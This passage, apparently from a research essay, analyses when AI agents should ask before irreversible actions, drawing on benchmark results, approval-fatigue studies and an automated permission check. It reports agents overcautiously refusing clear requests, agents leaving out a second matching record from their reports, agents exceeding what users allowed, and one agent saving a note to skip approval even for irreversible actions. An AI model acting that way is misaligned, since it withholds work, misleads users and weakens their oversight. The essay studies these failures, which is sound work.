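
Ji and colleagues don't report how often each agent held back when the intent and target were both clear, so we can't calculate the false alarm rate. They give action rates for each property separately, averaged over all levels of the other two. When the target was clear, the agents acted on 52% to 83% of requests, but three-quarters of those requests had vaguer intent. These averages fit both an agent that always acted on fully clear requests and one that often stopped to ask about them. UnderSpecBench therefore can't show whether the agents that asked the most questions, such as Claude Code with Haiku, were good at spotting gaps or just cautious.

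Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested whether models act when a request is clear and hold back when it is ambiguous. They used simpler tasks with irreversible actions, such as cancelling a reservation for a named customer. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra acted in 96% to 100% of runs when one record matched the name. They never acted when the search listed two matching records, or showed one and reported that there were two. These models can therefore hold back selectively, at least when the search reveals the ambiguity.

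Some other models often held back even when the request was clear. Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of the clear requests and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23%. Both held back whenever the search listed two records, so they would have scored perfectly on a test containing only ambiguous requests.

The three newest models also failed when the search returned only the first match and didn't indicate that there was a second. They acted in 93% to 100% of these runs, because nothing in their input suggested a problem. More caution alone wouldn't help. Such a result looks much like a single match, so a more cautious agent would also ask more often when only one record exists. The tool has to report that there are more records. In a hand-picked sample of 418 search tools, Zhao and colleagues found only four that clearly returned just the first match, three of them in benchmarks. About two in five of the deployed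 tools that limit their results don't indicate when they have left some out, but nearly all of those have a limit of at least ten records, so they would show a second match.

### How far the threshold should move

Under the earlier rule, a question is worth asking when the chance of a gap is above c/(rL). Here we can replace the chance of a gap with the chance that the agent has picked the wrong object, which already accounts for lucky guesses.

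Two UnderSpecBench tasks show how much L, the time lost to a wrong guess, can vary. In one, the agent must disable a developer's experimental workflow (a set of automated steps). If it disables the wrong workflow, suppose someone notices and turns it back on, with 15 minutes lost in total. In the other, the agent must delete a temporary sample from a dataset. If it deletes the wrong data and there is no backup, suppose collecting the data again takes two working days, or 960 minutes. As before, asking a question takes 5 minutes and an answer prevents 80% of the loss.

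| Task | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of a wrong target is above |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a workflow | 15 minutes | 5 / (0.8 × 15) = 42% |
| Delete a data sample | 960 minutes | 5 / (0.8 × 960) = 0.65% |

The loss is 64 times as large for the second task, so the error probability above which an agent should ask is 64 times lower. At the benchmark's average error rates, an agent should disable the workflow without asking when the target has a unique name (a 9.6% chance of a wrong target) and ask when the target is described most vaguely (a 75.1% chance). For the data sample, it should ask in both cases. The agents in UnderSpecBench behaved as though the threshold barely changed with the size of the loss.

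Making an action reversible raises the threshold again. If the storage system kept deleted data for a month and restoring it took 15 minutes, the threshold for deleting the sample would also be 42%. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the general point that a better model or prompt can't make a completed action easier to undo. That requires changing the tools or the order of the work.

When a mistake is easy to correct, acting and letting the user object can be better than asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested a method that weighs asking a question against having to correct a mistake later. On ambiguous factual questions, the method was almost as accurate as a competing one (0.57 compared with 0.58) and asked 3.6 questions instead of 6.9.

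But users can only correct a mistake they know about. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a reversible action. The previously cautious agents acted more often, as they should. But when the search showed one matching record and reported that a second existed, 11 of the 12 agents that acted mentioned the second match in at most half of those runs. If nobody notices the wrong workflow for a week, the mistake will waste far more than 15 minutes.

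### When users approve without reading

At a threshold of 0.65%, an agent could ask about 150 needless questions for each wrong deletion it caught and still break even. This assumes that the user keeps reading the questions as carefully as the first one, which is unlikely given the earlier figures on automatic approval in Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for carelessness, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

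Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. But other evidence is consistent with the results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

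A needless question can also lead a user to stop an agent from asking useful ones. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asked for confirmation before deleting a file from a developer's own machine, and the developer told it to "just do it". The agent then saved a note to act without approval in future, "even for irreversible actions".

Suppose an agent makes 100 deletions, five of them on the wrong data, and each mistake loses the user 960 minutes. If the user approves every deletion in five seconds and catches 13.6% of the mistakes, the prompts take 8 minutes and prevent about 650 of the 4,800 minutes of loss. If the agent instead asks a specific question about each of the 20 most doubtful deletions, which include four of the five mistakes, the questions take 100 minutes and prevent about 3,070 minutes of loss. The second approach saves much more time, but only if the agent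 can tell which deletions are doubtful and the user reads the questions properly. One sign that users may pay more attention to less routine requests is that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of the permission prompts.

An automated check can review every action without tiring. Claude Code's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user allowed. In these misses, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
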